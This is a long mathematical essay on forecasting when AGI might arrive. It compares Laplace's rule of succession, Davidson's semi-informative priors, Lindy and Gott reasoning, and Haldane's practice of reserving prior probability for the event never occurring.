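As the number of virtual successes, v, shrinks toward zero, the beta prior concentrates near p = 0 and p = 1. If v could be exactly zero, the prior would put probability 1/300 on success at the first attempt and 299/300 on success being impossible. This would be a weighted version of the earlier coin example, in which one failure shows that every later attempt will fail too. The probability that AGI never arrives would then be 99.7%, but for any v above zero, even one in a billion, it is zero. A forecaster with such a tiny v would in practice act like someone who thinks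 AGI is almost certainly impossible, while still being committed to its eventual arrival.

Davidson acknowledges this commitment, writing that "AGI will happen eventually, even if it's not for a very long time", as long as the inputs to AI research increase without limit. With yearly trials, the input is time spent on serious research, so a year without any does not count as a trial. The model therefore predicts that research will succeed if it continues for long enough, but not whether it will continue.

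### Are years of research like repeated trials?

The rule of succession assumes that p, the underlying chance, is the same every year, so a failed year leaves researchers no nearer to success. Another reader in the comments under *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* disputes this assumption. The reader argues that the first attempts at any invention had practically no chance, and that later attempts did little better until the necessary knowledge and materials were in place, after which success became almost inevitable.

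The two readers draw opposite lessons from the light bulb. The critic points out that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could not have made one in hundreds of years. Inventors had produced short-lived electric lights early in the nineteenth century, and an incandescent bulb was patented about 40 years before Edison's. Edison's search through filaments was the last part of a much longer effort, and that part may well have resembled a lottery, even though the effort as a whole did not.

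The critic seems right about the first few years of research, and Davidson concedes that AGI could not have arrived then. But the objection is to when AGI will arrive, not whether it will. If success does become almost inevitable once the groundwork is done, the hazard ends up higher than Laplace's rule implies.

A more serious problem for the claim of certainty is that the history of inventions contains only things people managed to invent, and Davidson's 11 ambitious goals are likewise all successes. He tries to correct for this selection in his conservative estimate, but although a list of successes can show how long successes take, it can't show what proportion of ambitious goals people never reach.

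Davidson asks whether his method would give too much probability to finding the philosopher's stone. He answers that in that case a forecaster should use a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start, and more initial weight on the goal being impossible. The first two changes only postpone the discovery, so without the third, the alchemists would still be certain to succeed if they kept trying.

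Davidson offers several replies to the objection that AI research is not a series of trials with a constant chance of success. One is to start counting later. If AGI had no chance of arriving in the field's first ten years, for example, the count can begin in 1966. He admits that this is crude, because the chance would rise gradually instead of jumping up in a single year. Another reply is to use models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He finds that after a few decades, these models give yearly chances within a factor of two of the simple model's.

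His third reply, in Appendix 12 of the report, is to drop the trials altogether. Any beta prior implies a distribution over the year in which the first success comes, called a beta-geometric distribution. With one virtual success, the probability that it comes on trial n is

S(n − 1) − S(n) = b/((b + n − 1)(b + n)).

A forecaster can use this distribution to describe their uncertainty about how long AGI will take without believing that any year was a random trial. Davidson concedes that there is then no particular reason to choose this family of distributions. He argues that the choice hardly matters, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The forecaster can set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls, and any other reasonable curve with the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years should give a chance for 2020 to 2036 within a factor of two of this one's.

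Even if this argument succeeds, it supports only the forecasts for the next few decades. Suppose the hazard t years after the start is 300/(300 + t)² per year. It begins at 1/300, like Davidson's central case, and gives a 22% chance of AGI in the first hundred years, compared with his 25%. After 64 failures, it gives a 3.4% chance by 2036, compared with his 4.2%. By his standard the two models agree. But this hazard adds up to 1 over all time, so it leaves a 37% probability that AGI never arrives.

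Appendix 12 considers only distributions whose probabilities over finite dates add up to 1, so it does not test this possibility. It ends by listing 11 other distributions that Davidson thinks his framework cannot approximate and that might be worth trying. But two are closely related to the framework. The Yule–Simon distribution is the beta-geometric with one virtual failure, and the Lomax distribution is what the framework approaches as trials become shorter. More importantly, all 11 make arrival certain, so trying them would change the expected dates but not the probability that the event never occurs.

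One academic who reviewed the report was more worried about changes in the chance of success. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. The reviewer suspected there were many other such factors nobody had thought of. Davidson accepted that his results probably omit some and should count as only one perspective.

Changes of this kind can undermine the certainty as well as the dates. Suppose that a forecaster follows Laplace in treating every first-year chance p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, but thinks that success gets harder, perhaps because researchers try the best ideas first. The chance in year n is p/n² instead of p. For a given p, the probability of never is

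(1 − p)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/9)… = sin(π√p)/(π√p),

by a formula of Euler's. Averaging over p gives 4/π², or about 41%. The forecaster starts with Laplace's 50% for the first year and gives no probability to p = 0, yet now there is a substantial chance that success never comes. So certainty under the rule of succession depends on the assumption that the true chance does not decline. Learning from failure makes the *estimated* chance fall about as fast as 1/n, which is too slow to leave any probability of never. A decline in the true chance can be faster.

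The same reviewer objected to expressing this much uncertainty as a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias may both give heads a probability of 1/2. The number of virtual successes reflects part of this difference in knowledge. After ten tails, the first person still says 1/2, while someone who started from Laplace's uniform prior says 1/12. But the reviewer wanted forecasters to keep a set of priors, each with its own weight, and to use a decision rule that guards against large regrets. Davidson replied that merging the priors into one probability is fine for anyone who wants to maximise expected utility, and that comparing decision rules would have required a much more ambitious report. Beta priors can give very different probabilities for 2036, but they all give "never" a probability of exactly zero, so a larger set would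 help with the probability of never only if it included a different kind of prior.

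## Lindy reasoning: long absence predicts long absence, but not forever

A forecaster can get almost the same numbers as Laplace's rule without counting trials. People have tried to build AGI for 70 years without success, so perhaps they should expect to wait about another 70. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which, after 66 years of failure, the rule implies even odds of success within the next 67.

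This applies the Lindy effect to the absence of AGI. The longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the effect in 1982 after Lindy's, a deli that featured in an article about comedians' careers. Nassim Taleb later developed it in *Antifragile*, where he gives the example of a book that has been in print for 40 years and can be expected to stay in print for another 40.

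### Median waits and mean waits

The usual formula for the Lindy effect is the Pareto distribution. If t is the time since the search began, and t₀ is some early date in it, the survival curve from t₀ onwards is

S(t) = (t₀/t)^α,

where α is a positive number. This is the curve found earlier for a hazard of c/t, with α in place of c. After t years without the event, the chance of a further wait longer than w is (t/(t + w))^α, which depends only on the ratio of w to t. Setting it to one half gives the median wait:

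w = t × (2^(1/α) − 1).

As before, the mean wait is t/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

The median wait therefore equals the age when α = 1, and the mean wait equals the age when α = 2. Ord points out that people use both as definitions of the Lindy effect although they can't both be true. For AGI after 70 years, the difference is large:

| α | Hazard now, per year | Median wait | Mean wait | AGI within 10 years | No AGI for another 700 years | Never |
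|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.7% | 210 years | infinite | 6.5% | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 70 years | infinite | 12.5% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 29 years | 70 years | 23% | 0.8% | 0 |

The last column is zero because a hazard of α/t adds up to infinity for every positive α. The claim that the median wait always equals the age also implies that AGI is certain to arrive eventually. If there is a median wait today, there is a date by which the probability of no AGI will have halved. If there is still a median wait on that date, the probability will have halved again by some later date, and so on, so it goes to zero. Anyone who could name a date by which AGI had even odds of arriving, however long the failure had lasted, is therefore committed to AGI arriving eventually.

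A looser definition of the Lindy effect requires only that the expected remaining wait grows with age, which happens whenever the hazard keeps falling. This doesn't guarantee that the event will eventually occur. With the earlier hazard, which started at 5% a year and shrank exponentially, the median remaining wait grew each time the event failed to occur, but there was a chance it would never occur.

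### Unknown hazards that stay constant or rise

Ord shows that the Lindy effect can appear even when nothing about the object changes. Suppose the true hazard is a constant k, and the forecaster thinks k is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and K. Averaging the survival curves over k gives

S(t) = (1/K) × ∫₀^K exp(−kt) dk = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt).

The exponential term soon becomes negligible, which leaves 1/(Kt), a Pareto curve with α = 1. This is the continuous version of Laplace's rule. Ord's example is a radioactive atom of an unknown isotope. The atom doesn't become more stable as an observer waits for it to decay.

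The estimated hazard can keep falling only if k might be arbitrarily close to zero. A forecaster who is sure that the yearly hazard of AGI is at least 1% will never give an estimate below 1%, however many years pass without AGI.

One comment on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objects that technology improves, so the chance of building AGI should rise over time. Ord's model of a hazard k × t^β with unknown k, described earlier, allows for this when β is positive. The average survival curve is

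S(t) = (β + 1) × (1 − exp(−K t^(β+1)/(β + 1))) / (K t^(β+1)),

which eventually falls as 1/t^(β+1). So α = β + 1. If the true hazard rises in proportion to time, β is 1 and α is 2. The estimated hazard then falls as 2/t although the true hazard rises every year, because each year without the event lowers the estimate of k by more than enough to offset the rise. After 70 years the median wait is 29 years instead of 70.

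The effect disappears if the true hazard grows exponentially. The estimate then stops falling and settles at the growth rate, so a hazard that grows by 5% a year gives an estimate of about 5% a year. Ord suggests this may be why people don't show the Lindy effect, since human death rates rise exponentially in later life.

In all these models the true hazard never declines, so, as with Laplace's rule, a uniform prior leaves no chance of never.

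### Gott's random visit

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist, argued for a similar rule without mentioning hazards. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's existence, so there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half. At the start of that middle half, the future is three times as long as the past, and at the end it is a third as long. That gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

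Gott's rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least another Y times its present age, which is the Pareto curve with α = 1. The rule gives the absence of AGI a 95% chance of lasting between 1.8 and 2,730 more years. Gott tested it on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day the argument appeared in *Nature* in 1993. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95% range.

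But although the rule works for a collection of plays of all ages, it may not work for one play of known age. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that a randomly chosen moment has an even chance of falling in the first half of a thing's life. Once you know the thing's age, however, the prediction depends on how long such things usually last. For each of six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined because, he said, the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. None of the six reached twice its age.

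Caves also discusses a case closer to AGI, in which people kept trying for something and failing. The Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. In 1996, Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, whereas assuming that every team was equally likely to win each year would have given 26%. They won in 2005, but one win can't settle which forecast was better. Still, Gott's rule ignored the number of teams, which was obviously relevant. Caves would use the rule only when nothing is known about how long something might take or last.

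Gott's second derivation is Bayesian and starts from a "vague" prior, which gives equal probability to every order of magnitude of the total duration T, so its density is proportional to 1/T. Gott then multiplies by another 1/T, because the longer something lasts, the less likely a random visit is to find it at exactly its present age. The result is proportional to 1/T² for durations longer than the present age, which again gives α = 1.

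Caves finds a mistake in the second step. Something that lasts longer is in progress at more moments, so a random visitor is more likely to come across it. That adds a factor of T, which cancels the extra 1/T. The correct procedure is to rule out durations shorter than the present age and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. To get Gott's rule, a forecaster would have to start with a prior proportional to 1/T².

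This correction affects the probability that an event never occurs. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI will never arrive, in which case T is infinite. Gott's extra factor of 1/T is then zero, so the 20% would drop to zero as soon as the forecaster learned how long the search had lasted. Under Caves's procedure, the 20% rises, as in the earlier calculations. Caves must be right, because 70 years of failure can't be evidence that AGI will eventually arrive.

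### A version of Laplace's rule without trials

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach Gott's formula from a different problem, which is that the answer Laplace's rule gives depends on the length of a trial. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade if one trial is a decade, but 11/21, or 52%, if one trial is a year. With N trials in the past decade, the chance is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

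For a general period, divide the past T years into N trials. The next t years then contain Nt/T trials, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of no event in them of

(N + 1)/(N + 1 + Nt/T).

As N grows, this approaches

(1 + t/T)^(−1),

which no longer depends on the length of a trial. If t is Y times T, it equals 1/(1 + Y), exactly as in Gott's rule.

The certainty that the event will happen comes from an assumption Sevilla and Erdil add. They first try a prior proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the event's yearly rate, because this prior stays the same whether time is measured in years or days. After S events in T years, the chance of no events in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−S). But if S is zero, this equals 1 for every t, so an event that has never happened is certain never to happen. Sevilla and Erdil call that result absurd and add one virtual success, which changes the exponent from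 0 to −1. The chance of no events then approaches 0 as t grows, so the probability that the event never happens is 0 instead of 1.

Sevilla and Erdil also derive the formula from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers the computer programs that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Their version allows only programs that print some number of zeros and then print ones forever, where a one stands for success. They acknowledge that this version, like all rules of succession, assumes success will come eventually. If the program that prints only zeros were allowed, it would gain weight as failures accumulated. The agreement between their derivations and Gott's rule is therefore not independent evidence that AGI will arrive.

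### When a random walk never reaches the floor

Taleb (2024), in *Lindy as a Distance from an Absorbing Barrier*, traces the Lindy effect to the random walk described earlier, which ends when it hits a floor. Without drift, α eventually becomes 1/2, so Ord notes that the median remaining wait is three times the current age. For AGI, the height above the floor can represent the remaining distance to AGI, which progress lowers and newly discovered difficulties raise.

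The formula given earlier for a drifting walk that starts one unit above the floor extends to any starting height. Suppose the walk starts at height x₀, drifts upwards by μ a year on average, and has variance σ² per year. To fall by x + y, it must first fall by x and then by y, and its past doesn't affect its future. The chance of ever falling by x therefore has the form exp(−cx) for some number c. Over a short time dt, this chance must stay the same on average. The average of exp(−cx) after a small step is its old value multiplied by

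exp(−cμ dt + c²σ² dt/2),

so the exponent must be zero. That leaves c = 0 or c = 2μ/σ². If the drift is zero or downwards, c is 0 and the walk is certain to hit the floor. If the drift is upwards, the second solution applies, and

P(never) = 1 − exp(−2x₀μ/σ²).

*Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (2007) reviews models in which an event happens when a random process reaches a boundary. It gives the same formula for the chance that the process ever reaches the boundary.

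A record of failure may provide almost no evidence about such a drift. For example, a random walk that starts at height 10, with a variance of 1 per year and no drift, has a 77% chance of staying above the floor for 70 years but no chance of staying there forever. With an upward drift of 0.01 a year, the 70-year chance rises only to 79%, but the chance of never hitting the floor rises to 18%. Someone who initially considers the two walks equally likely would raise their probability that the floor is never hit from 9% to 12% after 70 years without a hit.

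Under this model, arrival is therefore certain only if there is no chance of an upward drift. Steady progress in AI would mean a downward drift, which guarantees arrival, with a finite average wait of x₀ divided by the rate of descent. A downward drift also ends the Lindy effect, because the hazard eventually levels off instead of falling towards zero.

### Forecasting when the path becomes clear

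In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a Pareto distribution to predict a different event, the point when researchers would have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI required. They compared this point to the moment a plane starts taxiing to the runway. They justified the Pareto with an argument from units of time, a connection to stable distributions, and Laplace's reasoning applied to an unknown constant hazard.

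The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein worked, announced the paper in *New Paper* (2013) and quoted its practical conclusion that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median. For example, if the median wait is 70 years, a Pareto distribution with α = 1 gives a 12.5% chance of the event within ten years, while a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 years gives less than 1%.

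An AI-generated abstract of the paper gives a 13% chance of taxiing within 30 years and a 20% chance of it 40 to 90 years from now. These figures can't both come from one Pareto distribution, because its hazard rate falls over time. A 13% chance in the first 30 years allows at most about a 17% chance between years 40 and 90.

Under a Pareto distribution, the path to AGI is certain to become clear at some point. This doesn't make AGI itself certain, because people could still lose the means to build it or decide not to.

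### Choosing the clock

The forecast depends heavily on when the count begins. Davidson's central forecast, which assumes one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, is a Pareto curve with α = 1 and time counted from 299 years before 1956. Lindy reasoning gives the same forecast if you assume the search began in 1657.

Other estimates count from a much later date. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, considers the view that AGI requires a breakthrough as large as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Nine years have passed since then, so the post estimates a wait of another nine, with a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, it estimates a wait of 16 years, with a 25% chance of the advance coming within five. The next table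 applies the same starting dates to AGI itself, with α = 1.

| Clock starts | Absence by 2026 | Median further wait | AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1657 | 369 years | 369 years | 2.6% |
| 1956 | 70 years | 70 years | 12.5% |
| 2010 | 16 years | 16 years | 38% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 9 years | 53% |

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends counting from when the event became significantly more likely, and averaging over several start dates if no single date stands out. For AGI, this means judging which past research was a serious attempt, and that judgement affects the forecast more than the record of failure does. Averaging over start dates still assigns zero probability to the event never occurring.

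The formula also has a weakness when the search starts late. With α = 1, it gives even odds of success within another year after one year of searching, and within another hour after one hour. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule to forecast periods much longer than the one observed, or using it when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The Lindy effect also gives no rule for choosing which duration to extrapolate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies it to rapid progress in AI, which it dates from 2019, and expects about seven more years of such progress, with a 22% chance of less than two. That progress could lead to AGI, but applying the Lindy effect to the seventy years without AGI suggests a long wait.

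### Calibrated but inaccurate

A Lindy estimate predicts that a person's remaining life will equal their current age. Ord proves that, for any set of finite lifespans, if you make this estimate throughout each person's life, half of the estimates will be too low and half too high. But they can still be very inaccurate. Suppose everyone lives to exactly 80. The method gives a ten-year-old ten more years and a 70-year-old 70 more, and its average error is 40 years, while someone who knew this lifespan would make no error.

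The same applies to AGI. If it arrives in 2036, 80 years after the field began, Lindy forecasts made before 1996 will have predicted too early a date, and those made after 1996 too late a date. The 2026 forecast of another 70 years would be 60 years too late. The even balance of errors also depends on AGI arriving at some point, because if it never does, all of these forecasts are too early.

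## Reserving probability for never from the start

Laplace's rule, Davidson's generalisation of it and the standard Lindy formulas all give "never" a probability of zero. On another view, this is a mistake in the prior. Someone who doesn't know whether an event will ever happen should set aside some probability for "never" at the start and raise it as the event keeps failing to occur. Statisticians came to this view by asking how far a run of observations can support a general law.

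### The objection to Laplace's rule

"Every attempt to build this technology fails" is a general law, like "all ravens are black". After many failures in a row, Laplace's rule assigns a high probability to the next attempt failing too, but it still assigns the law a probability of zero.

Augustus De Morgan, the English mathematician who promoted Laplace's work, at first defended this result. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) quotes him arguing in 1838 that no finite experience gives any probability to the claim that the future will always match the past. By 1847 he was less comfortable with the result. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes his example of 100 instances that all agree, with 1,000 more to examine. Laplace's rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing, which De Morgan called "at variance with all our notions".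 He concluded that Laplace's probabilities were only minimum values, which other knowledge could raise.

In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad found the same difficulty in finite collections. Suppose a collection has N members, and the number with some property is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N. If the first m members examined all have the property, the probability that all N have it is (m + 1)/(N + 1). If there are a million ravens in the world, someone who has seen 100, all black, should then give "all ravens are black" a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

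The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys later called Broad's result "preposterous" because it meant that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees would always bear apples. Between 1919 and 1923, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch responded by giving the law itself a share of the prior that did not shrink as the collection grew (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015, *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*).

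Reserving probability for a law can be criticized for assuming the desired answer, but Zabell argues that Laplace's prior already assumes one. Giving a law probability zero amounts to certainty that it is false. Jeffreys made a similar point into a rule that a theory of inference must not deny any empirical proposition in advance. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, find this rule unclear in practice, since a physical theory may have good reason to exclude some propositions. But they accept that a prior should be as inclusive as possible where existing knowledge excludes nothing. By that standard, a forecaster who gives "AGI never arrives" a probability of zero needs a positive reason to be certain that it will arrive, which ignorance about AGI doesn't provide.

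### Haldane's rule

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expressed the idea as a formula in a short 1932 paper. He considered cases in which a large sample contains no example of something and there is some reason to think that none exists. His examples included an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and a hydrogen atom with an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1.

Let q be the prior probability that the chance of success, p, is exactly zero. Haldane's simplest case spreads the remaining 1 − q evenly over all values of p between 0 and 1. The first part of the prior survives any number of failures, and the second part survives n failures with probability 1/(n + 1), as under Laplace's rule. So

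S(n) = q + (1 − q)/(n + 1) = (nq + 1)/(n + 1).

Going from n to n + 1 failures lowers this by (1 − q)/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the drop by S(n) gives the hazard after n failures:

(1 − q)/((n + 2)(nq + 1)).

For large n this is close to (1 − q)/(qn²), so the hazard falls as 1/n² instead of 1/n. Its sum is finite, consistent with S(n) levelling off at q. With q = 1/2, the successive chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the probability that the event never occurs is 1/2.

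Haldane's paper prints the hazard with 1 in the numerator instead of 1 − q, an apparent misprint that Wagenmakers and colleagues corrected. They point out that the printed formula gives success a positive chance even when success is impossible (q = 1). With q = 1/2, the misprint doubles every hazard and lowers the probability that success never occurs from 50% to 22%.

After n failures, the probability of never is q divided by S(n), or

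q(n + 1)/(nq + 1).

As Haldane noted, the probability of never approaches 1 as failures accumulate, however small q is. It reaches one half after 1/q − 2 failures. The table counts each year as one trial.

| Share reserved for never | Chance of success in the next year, after 70 failures | Never, after 10 failures | Never, after 70 failures | Never, after 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
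| One in a million | 1/72 | 0.001% | 0.007% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1/124 | 10% | 42% | 91% |
| 10% | 1/640 | 55% | 89% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 1/5,184 | 92% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

A forecaster who reserves a probability q of one in a million for never makes practically the same predictions as Laplace's rule for thousands of years, because the hazard starts to fall as 1/n² only after about 1/q failures. With larger values of q, the probability of never rises very quickly as failures accumulate, mostly because the rest of the prior still follows Laplace's rule, which makes early success likely, so each early failure is substantial evidence for never.

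Reserving probability for never also matters for long-run predictions. Computers have verified that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of an exception among the next 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers, while Haldane's rule with q = 1/2 gives a chance below one in 10¹⁸. After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of another 71 years without it, and Haldane's rule gives 99.3%.

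In Haldane's hydrogen example, a law with a reserved share of probability turned out to be false. Early in 1932, the chemist Harold Urey and two colleagues reported deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2.01. A single occurrence like this reduces the probability that the event never occurs to zero, whatever it was before.

So a forecaster who reserves some probability for never can still recognise success. Viewed from the start, reserving 10% lowers the probability of every possible date by a tenth, whereas reserving nothing gives zero probability to the event never happening. The reduction is larger for someone making plans after many failures, because by then the same 10% has cut Laplace's chance for the next year from 1/72 to 1/640.

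It makes sense to single out a rate of exactly zero for a technology if there is a real possibility that something makes success impossible, because the rate would then be exactly zero and not just very low. In the same paper, Haldane gave a case with a biological reason to single out an exact value. As Etz and Wagenmakers explain, the plant *Primula sinensis* has 12 pairs of chromosomes. Two genes on different chromosomes appear in new combinations in exactly half of the offspring, on average. For two genes on the same chromosome, the rate can be anywhere below one half. Two genes chosen at random are on different chromosomes with probability 11/12, so Haldane put 11/12 of the prior on a rate of exactly 1/2. When 160 of 400 seedlings showed new combinations, that probability fell to 2.8%.

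Other ways of dividing the prior also give hazards that fall as 1/n². In 1933 Jeffreys gave one third each to "always", "never" and everything in between, for a finite collection. Wagenmakers and colleagues try one quarter each for "always" and "never" and one half for everything in between. The first failure rules out "always", and after n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 2/((n + 2)(n + 3)).

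### Rates close to zero

Haldane's rule is a special case of a general theorem. If an event has a fixed but unknown rate, the probability that it never happens equals the prior probability that the rate is exactly zero. The earlier proof, under Laplace's rule, covered separate trials with a fixed chance, but the theorem also holds in continuous time. It even holds for a hazard that changes, as long as only its overall size is unknown.

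Suppose the hazard is λg(t), where λ is an unknown constant and g(t) is a known function of time, such as the number of researchers at work. Let G(t) be the area under g up to time t, and assume it grows without limit. Given λ, the survival function is exp(−λG(t)). The earlier proof still works with exp(−εG(t)) in place of (1 − ε)^n, so S(t) approaches P(λ = 0), the probability that the event never occurs.

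Positive rates, however low, contribute nothing to this limit because they only delay the event. Suppose two forecasters each put 80% of their prior on a constant hazard of 5% a year. The first puts the remaining 20% on a rate of exactly zero, and the second spreads it evenly over rates between zero and one in a million a year. Both give a 20% chance of no event in the first 1,000 years. The first forecaster's figure stays at 20% forever, while the second's falls to 13% after a million years and 0.2% after 100 million.

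As failures accumulate, both forecasters become almost certain that the rate is below one in a million, but only the first becomes almost certain that the event will never happen. The updated probability of never is P(λ = 0) divided by S(t), so learning about a fixed rate can raise this probability only if it started above zero.

The theorem concerns the underlying rate, not the long-run frequency of successes. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that exceptions to a law can exist even when their frequency is zero. For example, the share of whole numbers that are prime goes to zero, yet there are infinitely many primes. The first arrival of AGI can happen only once, so its frequency over an endless series of years is zero whether or not it happens. A forecaster who reserves probability for never has to mean that every attempt will fail, which a frequency of zero does not imply.

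### Davidson's weight on impossibility

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a system of inductive logic in the 1950s that, like Laplace's rule, gave general laws a probability of zero. Critics counted this against it. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, Jaakko Hintikka and others fixed this in the 1960s and 1970s by letting predictions depend on how many kinds of outcome had occurred. If all the outcomes so far are of one kind, the law that all future outcomes will be of that kind keeps a probability above zero.

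Davidson notes that his framework, with one virtual success, is mathematically equivalent to one of Carnap's rules. It therefore has the same gap, which he fills by putting a separate weight on AGI being impossible (20% in the earlier example).

Each failure raises the weight on impossibility. If AGI is impossible, n failures in n trials are certain. If it is possible, the rule with one virtual success and b virtual failures gives them a probability of b/(b + n). So n failures multiply the odds of impossibility by 1 + n/b. For 64 failures, this factor is only 1.21 if the first-trial probability is 1/300 (b = 299), but 8.1 if it is 1/10 (b = 9).

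The next table gives Davidson's results for 2020, when he counted 64 failures. The Laplace row and the last column are additions to his results, calculated with the same formula.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, nothing reserved | AGI by 2036, 20% reserved | Weight on impossible after 64 failures | Weight on impossible after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% | 21% |
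| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% | 24% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% | 30% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% | 38% |
| 1/20 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% | 54% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% | 69% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 1.1% | 94% | 95% |

Once a forecaster assigns some probability to AGI being impossible, starting out more optimistic can lower the forecast. A forecaster who began with a 1/10 chance per year gives AGI by 2036 a lower probability than one who began with 1/50, because the optimist has more reason to conclude that AGI is impossible. With 20% reserved for impossibility, the chance of AGI by 2036 is at most 8.2%, which occurs when the first-trial probability is about 1/33.

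Davidson considers the large updates in the lower rows implausible. He doesn't think 64 years of failure should raise anyone's confidence that AGI is impossible from 20% to 67%. Since the formula is correct, he attributes the problem to the first-trial probabilities, and thinks the updates count strongly against values above 1/20 and weakly against those above 1/100.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the example allows only two explanations for the failures. Either AGI is impossible or it has a first-year chance of 1/10, so any probability the second explanation loses must go to the first. Suppose a forecaster instead starts with 20% on impossibility, 40% on a rule with a first-year chance of 1/10, and 40% on a rule with a first-year chance of 1/1000. After 64 failures, impossibility has 32%, the 1/1000 rule has 60%, and the 1/10 rule has 8%. Strong early optimism therefore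 need not lead to belief in impossibility if the forecaster also allowed for AGI being possible but hard.

Davidson adds that the table may overstate how much the reserved weight lowers his forecast, because someone who reserves 20% for never might raise the first-trial probability to compensate. His central case gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years. To keep this figure with 20% reserved, the first-trial probability has to rise from 1/300 to about 1/220. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.0%, compared with 4.2% when nothing is reserved. A forecaster can therefore reserve a substantial probability for never while hardly changing the forecast for the next few decades.

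The size of the update also depends on how trials are defined and when the count starts. Davidson's most aggressive rule based on computing power raises an initial 20% weight on the event being impossible to 50% by 2020, because computing power grew so much over those years. A rule based on researcher-years raises the same 20% to 33% if the count starts in 1956, but only to 25% if it starts in 2000, because fewer failed trials are counted.

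If each calendar year counts as a trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the probability that the event is impossible grows slowly. It takes 897 years of failure to rise from 20% to 50%, and 2,392 years to reach 50% from 10%.

For his overall forecasts, Davidson puts an initial probability of 10% on AGI being impossible in the central and high-end cases, and 20% in the low-end case. He says that he sets these weights by intuition. He also raises them to allow for the view that AGI requires so many independent achievements that it has almost no chance in its first hundred years. Treating a very hard event as impossible makes little difference to a forecast to 2036. But a very hard event will still happen if people keep trying, so Davidson's 10% is not purely an estimate of the probability that AGI never arrives.

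### Combining several models

Forecasters who are unsure which model is right often give each one a weight. Davidson does this with a prior over whole models, which he calls a hyperprior. He argues that the weights must change as failures accumulate, because early failures are less likely under models that assign a higher probability to early success.

Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 failures, the weights should be about 7%, 36% and 56%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, whereas keeping the weights equal would give 9.5%. The difference is small if all the first-trial probabilities are low. For example, with equal initial weights on 1/1000 and 1/10,000, updating lowers the probability only from 0.82% to 0.80%.

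Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, and possibly worse than leaving them alone, but an example changed his mind. A button is equally likely to be one that has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or one that can never make a sound. Someone who never updates the weights gives every press a 25% chance, which implies a 58% chance of a sound in the first three presses. But they also believe there is only a 50% chance that the button can make a sound at all. The correct figure for the first three presses is 44%. Someone willing to bet at both 58% and 50% could be certain to lose money.

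Over a long period, fixed weights on models can remove the chance that the event never happens. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models that both start with a hazard of 5% a year. In the first, the hazard stays constant, so the event is certain to happen eventually. In the second, the hazard shrinks exponentially by about a tenth each year. Its total hazard over all time is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, so the probability that the event never happens is exp(−0.5), or 61%.

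The right method is to average the two survival curves using the initial weights. The probability of never is then half of 0 plus half of 61%, or about 30%. If the forecaster averages the two hazards instead, the average hazard never falls below 2.5% a year, so the cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of never is zero.

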